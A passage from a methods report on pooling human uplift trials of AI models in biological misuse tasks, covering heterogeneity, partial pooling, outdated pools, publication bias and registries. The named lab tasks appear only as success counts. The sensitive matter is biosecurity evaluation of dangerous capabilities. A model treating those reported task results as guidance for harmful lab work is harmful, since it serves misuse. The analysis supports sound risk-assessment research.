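*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. A critic might therefore say that averaging the results of such different trials is pointless, because each trial addresses a different question.

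Taken that far, the objection would also rule out single trials, because every trial averages over people who differ in ability, motivation and skill with AI. A trial's result is still useful because it describes the average effect in a group the researchers defined. A meta-analysis can likewise describe the average effect in a defined family of trials, even if no trial in the family matches that average exactly. One such family is trials in which novices do laboratory work with either a current model or the internet alone.

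The objection is much stronger when nobody has defined the family. Suppose AI has no effect on laboratory work and improves test scores by 0.8 standard deviations. If three-quarters of the trials measure laboratory work, the rest measure test scores, and all get equal weight, the average effect is 0.2. If only a quarter measure laboratory work, the average is 0.6, even though the only difference is which trials researchers chose to run.

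An analyst should describe the family of trials before looking at the results, and should be able to say why someone would want to know its average effect. It is hard to give such a reason for "all uplift trials published so far".

### What a safety decision needs to know

Some decisions do depend on an average effect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, presents a framework for converting capability test results into estimates of risk. In one of its scenarios, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a complex pathogen. That is an average across a large group, and pooling suitable trials could help estimate it.

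The analyst would also need to know what share of people succeed without AI. With a pooled odds ratio of 2, a success rate of 1% rises to about 2%, while a rate of 20% rises to 33%. Only the second increase exceeds 10 percentage points.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model will help. A prediction interval gives a valid range for that effect only if the new model is like a random draw from the models already tested. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so the interval is likely to be centred too low.

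Extrapolating from a meta-regression avoids that problem but depends on having the right explanation for why results differ between trials. Suppose the next model in the invented example has a capability score of 6 and will have safeguards. The regression on capability alone predicts a risk ratio of about 5, while the one on safeguards alone predicts about 0.8. Both regressions fit the five trials well, but they lead to opposite decisions.

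The hardest question is about the most capable misusers. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. An average gain of 0.15 standard deviations could mean that everyone gains 0.15, or that 5% of people gain 3 and the rest gain nothing. The second case is far more worrying, but pooling average effects can't distinguish it from the first.

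In principle, the spread of scores could show whether a few people gained much more than the rest. If 5% of people gained 3 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the standard deviation in the AI arm would be about 19% larger than in the control arm. But with 30 people per arm, chance alone often produces a difference that large.

A better approach is to pool an endpoint that measures high performance. OpenAI compared averages and also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. If several trials reported such counts against the same standard, a meta-analysis could estimate how much AI raises the chance of a very good plan. But high thresholds leave few successes to analyse. On four of OpenAI's five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10.

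Even then, the participants would be volunteers who had agreed to follow the rules. Skilled attackers with months to spare and their own software tools are unlikely to enrol. The paper on Active Site's trial warns against using its results to estimate worst-case risk, and an average of several such trials would not be a suitable estimate either.

### When old trials dominate the pool

A meta-analysis becomes more precise as trials accumulate, but its estimate can become more out of date. In a hypothetical example, researchers run four trials a year, each with a standard error of 0.25, and always test the latest models. The true effect of the latest models rises by 0.2 standard deviations a year.

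| Year | True effect of the latest models | Expected average of all trials so far | 95% interval around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

By the third year, the interval no longer includes the latest models' effect of 0.8. It is a good estimate of the average effect over the whole period, but few decision-makers need that average. A random-effects model doesn't fix this, because it would typically widen the final interval only to about 0.33 to 0.67, still well below 0.8.

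Using only the fourth year's trials gives an estimate centred on 0.8, with an interval from about 0.56 to 1.04. That interval is twice as wide as the one from all the trials, but the estimate is of the fourth year's effect, which is the one of interest. If the effect were rising by only 0.02 a year, including the older trials would be better, because the gain in precision would outweigh the small bias. Whether to include them depends on how fast uplift is changing, which can't be estimated reliably from the existing trials.

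A result can become outdated even if the models stay the same. People are getting better at using AI, which should increase uplift, while AI features in ordinary search tools should reduce it. An old average could therefore be too high or too low, although rapid improvement in the models makes an underestimate more likely.

Publication adds a further delay. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, so the models were about six months older when the results appeared. Any report of a pooled estimate should therefore include the release dates of the models tested and the weight each generation receives. Old trials can still help with other parts of the analysis, such as estimating how often people succeed without AI. For estimating the effect of current models, a small pool of recent trials is usually more useful than a large pool made up mostly of 2023 results.

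## What existing pooled analyses have found

Researchers have pooled results within each of two misuse trials. Active Site combined results from five laboratory tasks, and Scale AI and SecureBio combined results from eight sets of biology questions. Anthropic has tested successive models in similar ways, so its trials might also be pooled. Larger meta-analyses of people working with AI cover ordinary tasks, but they give some idea of how much AI's effect can vary.

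### Active Site's five tasks

Only nine people completed Active Site's whole workflow. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, which contained far more successes. For each person and task,

log odds of success = the task's baseline + AI's effect on the task + the person's skill.

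The middle term applies only to the AI arm. Each person's skill term is the same across all five tasks, so someone who did well on one is expected to do well on the others. AI's effect differs by task, but the model assumes the five effects come from one bell curve and estimates its centre and spread.

That assumption leads to partial pooling, in which each task's estimate moves towards the average of all five. In a simple version, the weight on a task's own result is τ²/(τ² + s²), where *s* is the result's standard error and τ is the spread of AI's true effects across tasks. The rest of the weight goes to the average, so imprecise results move furthest.

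The last column of this table uses the simple version with τ set to 0.4. That version leaves out participants' skill, so the column illustrates the method but does not reproduce the published model. The counts follow from the published ratios.

| Task | AI arm (of 77) | Control arm (of 76) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
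| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Cloning DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Producing a virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.46 |

Cloning DNA is the only task on which the AI arm did worse, but partial pooling gives an estimate of a small benefit. That estimate depends on τ, and the odds ratio for cloning would be 1.36 if τ were 0.1 and 0.89 if τ were 1. Five tasks provide little evidence about which value is right.

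### Choosing the model and reading its results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared four models, with and without a term for participants' skill and with and without partial pooling. It scored them by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. These scores can be converted into a kind of average probability that each model gave to the actual outcomes. This was about 62% without the skill term and about 67% with it, a large improvement across 765 outcomes.

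Partial pooling improved the predictions by only a fraction of a percentage point. Partial pooling is still a reasonable assumption, but the data hardly test it. The scores also don't show whether AI helps, because all four models included an effect of AI.

Under the chosen model, the risk ratio for the three core tasks is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), and the probability that AI helps is 77.8%. For a new task of the same kind, done by new participants, the ratio is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) and the probability is 85.5%.

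The researchers conclude that a typical effect larger than about 2.6 is unlikely. I put less weight on that limit than on the central estimate, because the limit depends on how much AI's effect varies between tasks. With only five tasks, the estimate of that variation relies heavily on the prior distribution. The limit also applies only to tasks like these five, with similar participants and mid-2025 models.

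### Why five tasks are not five trials

All five results come from the same 153 people, and anyone who never attempted a task was counted as failing it, so a chance difference in ability between the arms would affect all five. The published counts show that success clustered in the same people. Of the 23 participants who produced a virus, nine (39%) also cloned DNA, compared with 17 of the other 130 (13%). Those nine are the people who completed the workflow, since participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

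This clustering reduces how much precision the extra tasks can add. If five results were independent and equally precise, averaging them would cut the standard error by 55%. If each pair had a correlation of 0.4, the cut would be only 28%, and the five tasks would give about as much precision as two independent ones. Active Site assumed a correlation of 0.4 between two of its tasks when planning the trial.

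The order of the tasks creates a further overlap. The AI arm's success rate at producing a virus was 1.54 times the control arm's, but more people in the AI arm had grown cells and could therefore try. Among those who had grown cells, 14 of 53 people with AI and 9 of 42 without it produced a virus, a ratio of 1.23. About half of the apparent benefit for virus production may thus be the benefit for growing cells, counted again. (This comparison is only rough, since AI may have changed who got that far.)

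All five tasks also took place in one laboratory, with the same training and the same restrictions on the control arm. If any of these conditions made AI look unusually helpful or unhelpful, a sixth task under the same conditions would have the same problem.

### How much weight a post-hoc model can bear

Active Site registered its main analysis before anyone knew which participants had AI, but it added the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose a method at that stage can unintentionally favour a more interesting answer, for example through their choice of tasks or priors.

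The choice of tasks seems to matter little. A simple weighted average of the odds ratios is 1.40 whether it includes all five tasks or only the three core ones. Leaving out one task at a time gives averages from 1.25 (without the cell-growing task) to 1.59 (without the DNA-cloning task). The researchers have published their code, so others can try different priors.

A meta-analyst would still have to choose between the raw and modelled results. The raw risk ratio for the workflow is 0.79, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.65. The model's interval for the same endpoint implies a standard error of about 0.31. Switching to the modelled result would reverse the direction of the trial's estimated effect and give the trial more than four times the weight. It is safer to use the registered endpoint in the main analysis and the modelled estimate in a second analysis, so that readers can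 see the difference.

### Scale AI and SecureBio's eight question sets

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a combined odds ratio of 4.16 across sets of questions or tasks that differ greatly in size. The virology troubleshooting test had 60 questions with two participants per question, while the long virology design set had one task with 15 participants. If these participant counts include both arms, the trial produced roughly 450 answers, about 390 of them from the ten participants without a science background.

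An average over such uneven sets depends on how the analyst weights them. Take only those two sets. Novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it on the troubleshooting test, and 0.534 and 0.582 on the design task. Three reasonable methods give three different answers:

| Method | AI arm's score relative to the control arm's |
|---|---|
| Average the two sets' scores, then take the ratio | 1.3 |
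| Take each set's ratio, then average on the logarithmic scale | 2.2 |
| Average all answers, then take the ratio | 2.8 |

The first method gives the design task as much influence as the troubleshooting test, and the last gives it one-eighth as much. Unplanned events can also affect the weights. Because a few participants found some questions from Humanity's Last Exam online, the researchers stopped using that very hard set early and collected more answers on the other sets.

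The 4.16 is probably not any of these simple averages. It corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after an adjustment for variability, but the AI arm averaged at least 25% on six of the eight sets. The adjusted figures most likely describe a typical person facing a typical question. If people have a 1%, 5% and 50% chance of answering three questions correctly, their chance on the middle question is 5%, but the average is 19%.

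An odds ratio for a typical question can be much larger than one based on overall accuracy. Suppose half the questions are hard, with a 5% success rate in the control arm, and half are easier, with a 60% rate. If AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 on every question, the rates rise to 17% and 86%. Overall accuracy rises from 32.5% to about 52%, so the odds ratio based on overall accuracy is only 2.2.

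If the 4.16 is an odds ratio of this kind, pooling it with Active Site's raw odds ratio of 0.78 exaggerates the disagreement between the two trials. Active Site's modelled estimates avoid the problem, because the researchers used the model to predict each person's results and then calculated risk ratios from those predictions.

Both trials' estimates also average over several AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of the messages in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial. In Active Site's trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Participants chose which models to use, so neither estimate describes the effect of any single model.

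### Anthropic's trials as a series

Anthropic is the obvious developer to check for a series of trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

Anthropic's trials form at least two series. In the trials on acquiring a weapon, groups of 8 to 10 people recruited through two contracting firms wrote plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. Anthropic describes these trials as evidence about help for non-experts. The virology protocol trials test whether AI helps experts, because Anthropic's next safety threshold concerns help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A single trend fitted to both series would confuse the effect of changing the AI models with the effect of changing the participants and the task.

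Every round of the virology series had the same type of participant, task and list of critical failures, but the time limit changed. Anthropic also changed the control arm, from 11 people in the Opus 4.5 round to one group of six for both later models.

There are two ways to estimate progress between rounds. An analyst can compare the AI arms directly, which assumes that the participants, grading and working conditions were equivalent. Or the analyst can calculate each round's uplift over its own control arm and compare those, which removes differences that affect both arms equally. The second method is fairer but much less precise. For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the standard error is

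√(1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/6) = 0.66 standard deviations,

compared with 0.43 for the direct comparison. Uplift would have to grow by almost 1.9 standard deviations for the fairer method to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The control arms' average scores can't show whether conditions were stable. *Section 2* and another account give different figures for the later average, but the arms had 11 and six people, so chance could easily explain the difference between the earlier and later averages with either figure.

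The "without AI" baseline may also be changing. Anthropic's policy measures a model's help against the tools available in 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy, but participants in a 2026 control arm use the internet of 2026. If that internet is more useful for the task, the trials understate uplift by the policy's standard, and the understatement grows over time.

The model in a trial may also differ from the one the public gets. Human trials take a long time, so Anthropic ran its trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier version without safeguards. It considers the two versions comparable in the relevant abilities because they performed similarly on automated tests. That is reasonable evidence, but a pooled analysis should record which version participants used.

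The virology rounds are therefore good enough to roughly estimate the average uplift from recent Claude models, if the analysis accounts for the shared control arm. They can't yet give a reliable rate of improvement.

### Meta-analyses outside misuse

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. But they generally did better than people without AI, which is the comparison an uplift trial makes.

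People and AI together tended to make worse decisions than the better of the two alone, but they did significantly better on content creation tasks. They also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, presumably because people overruled good advice.

Scale AI and SecureBio's trial partly fits this pattern. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices using models scored 0.253. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211.

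*AutoAnalysis*, a larger 2026 meta-analysis by the same three researchers, focuses on generative AI. The technology is therefore closer to that used in the misuse trials, but the tasks are still ordinary work.

### A starting assumption for heterogeneity

The 2024 meta-analysis also gives a rough idea of how much effects differ between experiments. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 for the average. If the 106 experiments had roughly equal weight, their results would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 × √106, or 0.84. Part of that variation is due to chance. If a typical experiment had a standard error of 0.3, tau would be nearly 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1.4 on the log odds scale.

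A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, a common choice for medical trials, puts only about a 0.5% probability on tau being above 1.4, compared with about 16% for a scale of 1. The wider prior therefore seems a better starting point for pooling misuse trials that use different models and tasks.

The 2024 figure could be too high or too low for misuse trials. It could be too high because its baseline is the better of the person and the AI, so it varies with the AI's own ability in a way that uplift over people alone may not. It could be too low because the misuse trials range from test questions to weeks of laboratory work and cover models released years apart. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis also predate the models in the recent misuse trials.

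The misuse trials themselves offer only weak guidance on heterogeneity. Active Site's five tasks show no detectable heterogeneity (Q is 2.3, compared with an average of 4 expected by chance alone), but a tau of up to about 0.8 on the log odds scale would also fit the data. Because all five results come from the same group of people, they probably agree more closely than results from separate trials would. The estimate of tau between Active Site's trial and the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio was about 1.07, though part of that may come from the trials' different kinds of odds ratio.

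For trials that share a task, a type of participant and a generation of models, a prior scale of 0.5 is defensible. For a broader pool, an analyst could use a scale of 1 in the main analysis and 0.5 as a check. If the conclusion changes between the two, it comes from the prior rather than the trials.

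## Trials that are never published

Medical researchers usually worry that published trials make a treatment look better than it is. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, note that statistically significant results that favour a treatment are more likely than others to be published, and tend to be published sooner. A meta-analysis of the published trials may therefore overestimate the true effect, as *Ten simple rules for interpreting and evaluating a meta-analysis* warns.

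In misuse trials, unpublished results could bias the estimate upward or downward. Unlike a drug company, which hopes to find a large effect, an AI company testing whether its model helps people plan an attack hopes to find a small one.

### How trials go missing

A developer has a reason to leave a high uplift estimate unpublished if it could lead to expensive obligations. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, the thresholds for weapons risk depend on how much uplift a model provides, and reaching one can oblige the company to act. Withholding high estimates would make the published average too low.

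Developers do publish some unwelcome findings, though. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it announced that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) states that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before Meta added safeguards. But both companies could point to safeguards as the solution, so their openness is weaker evidence of what a developer would do with an alarming result that it couldn't fix.

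Security review also tends to lower the average, because a trial in which AI helped a great deal is more dangerous to describe than one in which it didn't. But if reviewers object to the task itself, they may block the paper whatever the result, which doesn't bias the average.

Academic publishing has the opposite effect if journals and researchers lose interest in trials without a significant result. This may happen less here than in medicine. Active Site, Los Alamos, RAND and Esvelt all published misuse trials without a significant main result, and a finding that AI doesn't help would-be attackers is interesting in its own right.

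The effect of delay is harder to classify because it can bias the published average in either direction. By the time a slow trial is ready, its models may be obsolete, and the team may give up on publishing it. Laboratory trials are among the slowest and have so far shown smaller effects than many desk-based trials, so losing them would raise an average across all kinds of work. But while trials of the newest models remain unpublished, the average reflects older and probably less helpful models.

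| Reason a trial is missing | Results most likely to be lost | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's commercial interest | Large effects | Too low |
| Security review | Large effects | Too low |
| Academic preference for significance | Small or unclear effects | Too high |
| Delay | Slow trials and trials of new models | Could be either |

Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so the net bias is unknown. It probably depends on who ran the trials, since a pool of company trials is more exposed to the first two problems in the table and a pool of academic trials is more exposed to the third.

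### What the interviews show

The best available count of missing trials comes from Paskov and colleagues, who discussed 16 studies with practitioners. Three were not expected to be published, and four were still under review. Even if the 16 were a random sample of all uplift studies, the share that is never published could be from about 4% to 46%.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, starting from a literature search and then asking interviewees to suggest others. Only 16 agreed to take part, and they were not a random sample. Starting from the literature favours people who publish, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. Paskov and colleagues suspect that confidentiality rules kept company staff away. If so, the interviews mostly missed the people most likely to know about unpublished trials, and three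 in 16 is probably an underestimate.

The 16 studies also cover several fields. Six focused mainly on biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse to some degree. Misuse trials could well go unpublished more often than trials in education or software, where there is less to keep secret. The reasons given for the three missing studies were proprietary and security concerns, and we can't infer from these what the studies found.

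### A missing trial that may not exist

The mid-2026 narrative review that lists 11 biology trials also attributes a trial of novice uplift to Meta. According to the review, the Llama 4 model card mentions this trial but gives no results.

The card doesn't support that claim. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, which covers the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4, mentions only "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of chemical and biological risk. These could include a trial with human participants, but they could just as easily be test questions written by experts. Meta does leave out the results. For hacking, by contrast, Meta concludes in the same card that the models don't plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes.

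The Future of Life Institute's list of human uplift trials includes none for Meta, but it also leaves out the one that OpenAI published in 2024. An analyst shouldn't count an unpublished trial of Llama 4 as known to exist, but can't rule one out.

### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Statisticians can look for signs of missing trials in the published results. The simplest method is a funnel plot, which places each trial's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise trials at the top. The results of small trials vary more by chance, so without bias the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

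Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line through the trials:

y = a + bs + e.

Here *y* is a trial's estimated effect, *s* is its standard error and *e* is chance error. More precise trials get more weight. If effect size is unrelated to precision, the slope *b* should be close to zero. Some analysts also use *a*, the predicted effect in an infinitely large trial, as an estimate corrected for bias.

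The test can give false positives when the standard error depends on the effect. Sterne and colleagues note that this happens with odds ratios, and they recommend other tests for them. In Active Site's trial, for instance, one more success on the whole workflow would change both the estimated effect and its standard error.

Both methods assume that small trials go missing more easily than large ones. This is reasonable when trials go unpublished for lack of interest, because a large trial is hard to forget about. It is much less reasonable when trials are withheld after security review, because an alarming result is more convincing when it comes from a large trial, and reviewers then have more reason to withhold it. A missing large trial leaves no gap at the bottom of the funnel plot, where small trials are plotted.

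Some of the standard advice for reading the plot also assumes that bias runs in the usual direction. Sterne and colleagues suggest that publication bias is an unlikely explanation if small trials show less benefit than large ones, or if the missing trials seem to be those with highly significant results. In misuse research, withholding alarming results from small trials would produce this pattern.

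### Why these tests need more trials

As a rule of thumb, Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for funnel asymmetry with fewer than ten trials, and they think substantially more may be needed when true effects vary. An invented example shows why. Half the trials have 64 participants and a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations, and half have 16 participants and a standard error of 0.5. The true effect is the same in every trial, but bias inflates the average result of the small trials by a large amount, 0.5 standard deviations.

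| Number of trials | Chance that Egger's test detects the bias |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 76% |

With six trials, the test would miss this bias almost four times out of five. A significant result wouldn't prove bias either. If half of all six-trial pools had this bias and half had none, nearly one in five significant results would come from an unbiased pool.

Once an analyst separates laboratory work, test questions and written plans, each group contains far fewer than ten of the existing biology trials. Anthropic's virology rounds are also all of similar size, so their points would lie almost on a horizontal line and no funnel could appear.

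### Lopsided funnels without any bias

Combining different kinds of trial increases the number of trials but can make the funnel plot lopsided even if none are missing. Suppose AI has no effect in three 64-person laboratory trials and a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations in three 16-person planning trials. All six teams publish, and each result equals the true effect.

The standard errors differ by 0.25 and the effects by 0.8, so the slope of Egger's line is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. Extending the line to a standard error of zero gives a corrected effect of 0 − 3.2 × 0.25 = −0.8. An analyst who trusted the correction would conclude that AI makes people perform much worse, although it harmed nobody's performance in any of the trials.

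Real uplift trials could easily produce this pattern. Active Site's large laboratory trial found modest effects at most, while Anthropic's small virology trials found larger ones. The difference in effect probably has little to do with the number of participants.

The same problem arises in medicine. Several small trials suggested that intravenous magnesium saved lives after a heart attack, but a very large trial called ISIS-4 found no benefit. The funnel plot was clearly asymmetrical. However, many of the favourable small trials weren't statistically significant, so Sterne and colleagues doubt that publication bias fully explains the pattern. They suggest that flaws in the small trials or improvements in routine care may also have contributed.

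The result also depended on the pooling method. ISIS-4 had 90% of the weight in a common-effect analysis, which found no evidence of benefit. In a random-effects analysis, the small trials dominated and magnesium appeared to work. Sterne and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the two pooled estimates when a funnel plot is lopsided and the trials' results are inconsistent. This comparison is useful even with a handful of uplift trials, because it shows how much the result depends on the small ones.

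### Selection models

A selection model includes an explicit assumption about which results get published. In a simple version, trials with non-significant results are published at some fraction, *r*, of the rate for trials with significant results. The analyst then finds the values of the average effect, the between-study variance and *r* that best fit the published results.

In the invented 64-person trials from the start of the report, AI adds 8 points and 36% of trials are significant. This is how the published results would look under three values of *r*:

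| Publication pattern | *r* | Average published effect | Significant results expected among five published trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-significant results appear half as often | 0.5 | 9.4 points | 2.6 |
| All results equally likely to appear | 1 | 8.0 points | 1.8 |
| Significant results appear half as often | 2 | 6.9 points | 1.1 |

An analyst who knew *r* could use the model to correct the bias in either direction, but five trials are too few to determine *r*. The expected number of significant results differs by less than one between neighbouring rows, and chance typically moves the actual number by about one. An analyst who saw two significant trials out of five would therefore have no good way to choose between the rows.

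With so few trials, it is better to set *r* by hand and report the average under several values, including some above 1. Software designed for medicine may assume that significant results are easier to publish. If it does, it cannot correct an average that is too low.

Even the right value of *r* helps only if publication depends on statistical significance, but a security reviewer is more likely to care about how good the best plans were than about a p-value. Knowing why particular trials are missing may be more useful than any of these tests. Cochrane's handbook now includes ROB-ME, a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence.

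### How much could hidden trials change the answer?

An analyst who can't tell whether trials are missing can still work out what they would need to have found to change the conclusion. Suppose 13 published trials with equal weights have an average risk ratio of 1.65, and three more trials are hidden. (These numbers borrow the proportions from the interviews, counting the studies under review as published.)

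The logarithm of 1.65 is 0.50, so the logarithms of the 13 ratios add up to 6.51. To bring the pooled ratio down to 1, all 16 logarithms would have to add up to zero, so the three hidden trials would have to average −6.51 / 3 = −2.17, a ratio of 0.11. To raise the pooled ratio to 2, the total would have to be 16 × 0.693 = 11.09, so the hidden trials would have to add 4.58, an average of 1.53 each, or a ratio of 4.6.

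In general, if *k* published trials have a pooled ratio of *P*, then *m* hidden trials must average

exp(((k + m) × ln T − k × ln P) / m)

to move the pooled ratio to a target, *T*. Here are the results for both pools, along with a version in which the hidden trial is unusually large:

| Published trials | Hidden trials | Hidden average that brings the pooled ratio to 1 | Hidden average that raises it to 2 |
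|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1, with as much weight as the other four together | 0.61 | 2.4 |

The first two rows are similar because the hidden share is about one in five in both. But the smaller pool is much more fragile, because one trial is more likely to produce an extreme result than three trials are to average one. If each trial has a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, tau is 0.4 and the true average ratio is 1.65, an ordinary trial has about a 7% chance of showing a ratio of 4.3 or more, while three ordinary trials have about a 0.3% chance of averaging 4.6 or more. Both chances would be higher if someone had withheld the trials because their results were alarming.

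Unpublished trials could more plausibly raise these averages to 2 than lower them to 1. A ratio of 0.11 would mean that AI cut the success rate by almost 90%, and no published misuse trial has found a drop close to that size. A ratio above 4 would also be extreme, but the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio found one not far below that, with novices about 3.4 times as accurate with AI as without it.

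Statistical significance is easier to overturn than the average. Under the same assumptions about standard error and tau, the 95% interval for the 13 trials runs from about 1.16 to 2.34. If tau stayed at 0.4, three hidden trials with an average ratio of 0.61 would make the interval include 1.

The calculation can also be reversed to find how many hidden trials would change the result. If hidden trials typically had a ratio of 3, the four-trial average would need two of them to reach at least 2, and the 13-trial average would need seven. An analyst would have to know roughly how many hidden trials there are to judge whether those numbers are realistic.

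### Registering trials before they start

A trial registry would supply that number. Researchers register each trial before it begins, usually with its main endpoint and planned analysis, so there is a record of the trial even if its results are never published. Many medical journals won't publish a trial that wasn't registered in advance, a policy that Cochrane says could substantially reduce the effects of publication bias.

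Registration also stops researchers from choosing the most striking endpoint after seeing the results. Without a registered plan, a team in Active Site's position could have presented growing cells (risk ratio 1.25) as its main result instead of the whole workflow (0.79).

A registry shows whether a pool of trials is complete, though it doesn't guarantee access to their results. Sterne and colleagues argue that a meta-analysis restricted to registered trials should avoid publication bias if every registered trial has been published and reports the outcome of interest. They also describe a stronger check, in which researchers compared published drug trials with the results companies had submitted to regulators and found clear evidence of selective reporting. A similar check on uplift trials would require an outside body to hold the unpublished results.

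The journals' rule would have limited effect here, because developers report most of their trials in system cards. A developer may also have good reasons not to publish a full entry. The task description could be hazardous, and competitors could infer from the trial's date when a new model is coming.

Much less information would still be useful, because an analyst needs only the number of trials, the approximate size of each, and the broad type of task and participant for the hidden-trial calculation. An entry such as "a planning trial with 20 biologists, half of them using AI" would not help an attacker. If timing is sensitive, the developer could file the entry privately with a government institute before the trial and publish it when the model is released.

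The harder problem is that withholding a result can reveal what it was. Suppose one trial in five is alarming, and a developer withholds every alarming result along with 10% of the others for unrelated reasons. Out of 100 registered trials, it would withhold 20 alarming results and eight others, so anyone who noticed a missing result could be about 71% sure that it was alarming. A developer that foresaw this might refuse to register its trials, or not run them at all.

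The leak disappears if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the result. A developer could commit in advance to withholding the results of every trial that uses a certain kind of task, or to sending them all to the same outside body. Analysts would lose those results, but they would know how many such trials there were, and the published results would no longer be a biased selection.

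## Results published without the numbers needed for pooling

A published trial may be impossible to pool if, for example, its report gives a ratio of average scores but not the size of each group or the spread of scores. This is a milder problem than an unpublished trial, because analysts know the trial took place and can often recover the missing figure from other numbers in the report.

### The minimum a pool needs

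For each trial, an analyst needs to know:

- the number of people in each arm
- the number of successes in each arm, or the average score and standard deviation in each arm
- any overlap between arms or between participants' results
- the exact AI model and whether its safeguards were on

In a two-arm trial, the first two items are four numbers if the outcome is pass or fail, and six if it is a score.

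Overlap is the easiest item to forget. One control arm may serve two models, the same contractors may take part in several rounds, or people may work in teams. Results can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for AI safety tests, that one participant in a laboratory can contaminate shared equipment and spoil other people's samples. A standard error that treats those participants as independent would be too small.

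### What two system cards leave out

Anthropic has published more misuse trials than any other developer, so its system cards are the natural ones to check. This table compares three trials from its cards for the Claude 4 models (May 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) with the list above:

| Item | Claude 4: weapon acquisition plans | Opus 4.6: creative biology | Opus 4.6: virology protocols |
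|---|---|---|---|
| People per arm | "8-10" | 20 in total | Not given |
| Average scores | Given for every arm | Only a ratio of about 2 in the text | AI arm only in the text |
| Spread of scores | A "±" figure with no clear definition | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Overlap | One control arm for two models | Unclear | Control arm also used for Mythos Preview |
| Model and safeguards | Safeguards removed | Earlier version, safeguards removed | Earlier version, safeguards removed |

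The Claude 4 trial comes closest to usable. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% in the control arm, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. It also reports an uplift of 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, using a rubric that the graders had since updated. An analyst who took that model's result from an earlier document could pool scores from two different rubrics.

In the creative biology trial, the missing spread matters more than the missing arm sizes, because without it an analyst can't convert the scores to standard deviations. If Anthropic split the 20 biologists evenly, the standard error would be 0.45 standard deviations. A split of 15 and five would raise it to 0.52 and lower the trial's weight by only a quarter. Anthropic also compares people using Opus 4.6 with people using Opus 4.5, and it isn't clear whether the 20 include both groups or whether the groups shared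 a control arm.

The card reports that people with the model had "significantly fewer critical failures" in the virology trial, but its text gives neither a p-value nor the control arm's average. Anthropic has since published the arm sizes, which shows that they weren't too sensitive to release.

Other developers' reports have different gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers only benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, not uplift trials. All three developers had used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it, but also the only one to leave out the human experts' scores.

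### Recovering a missing standard error

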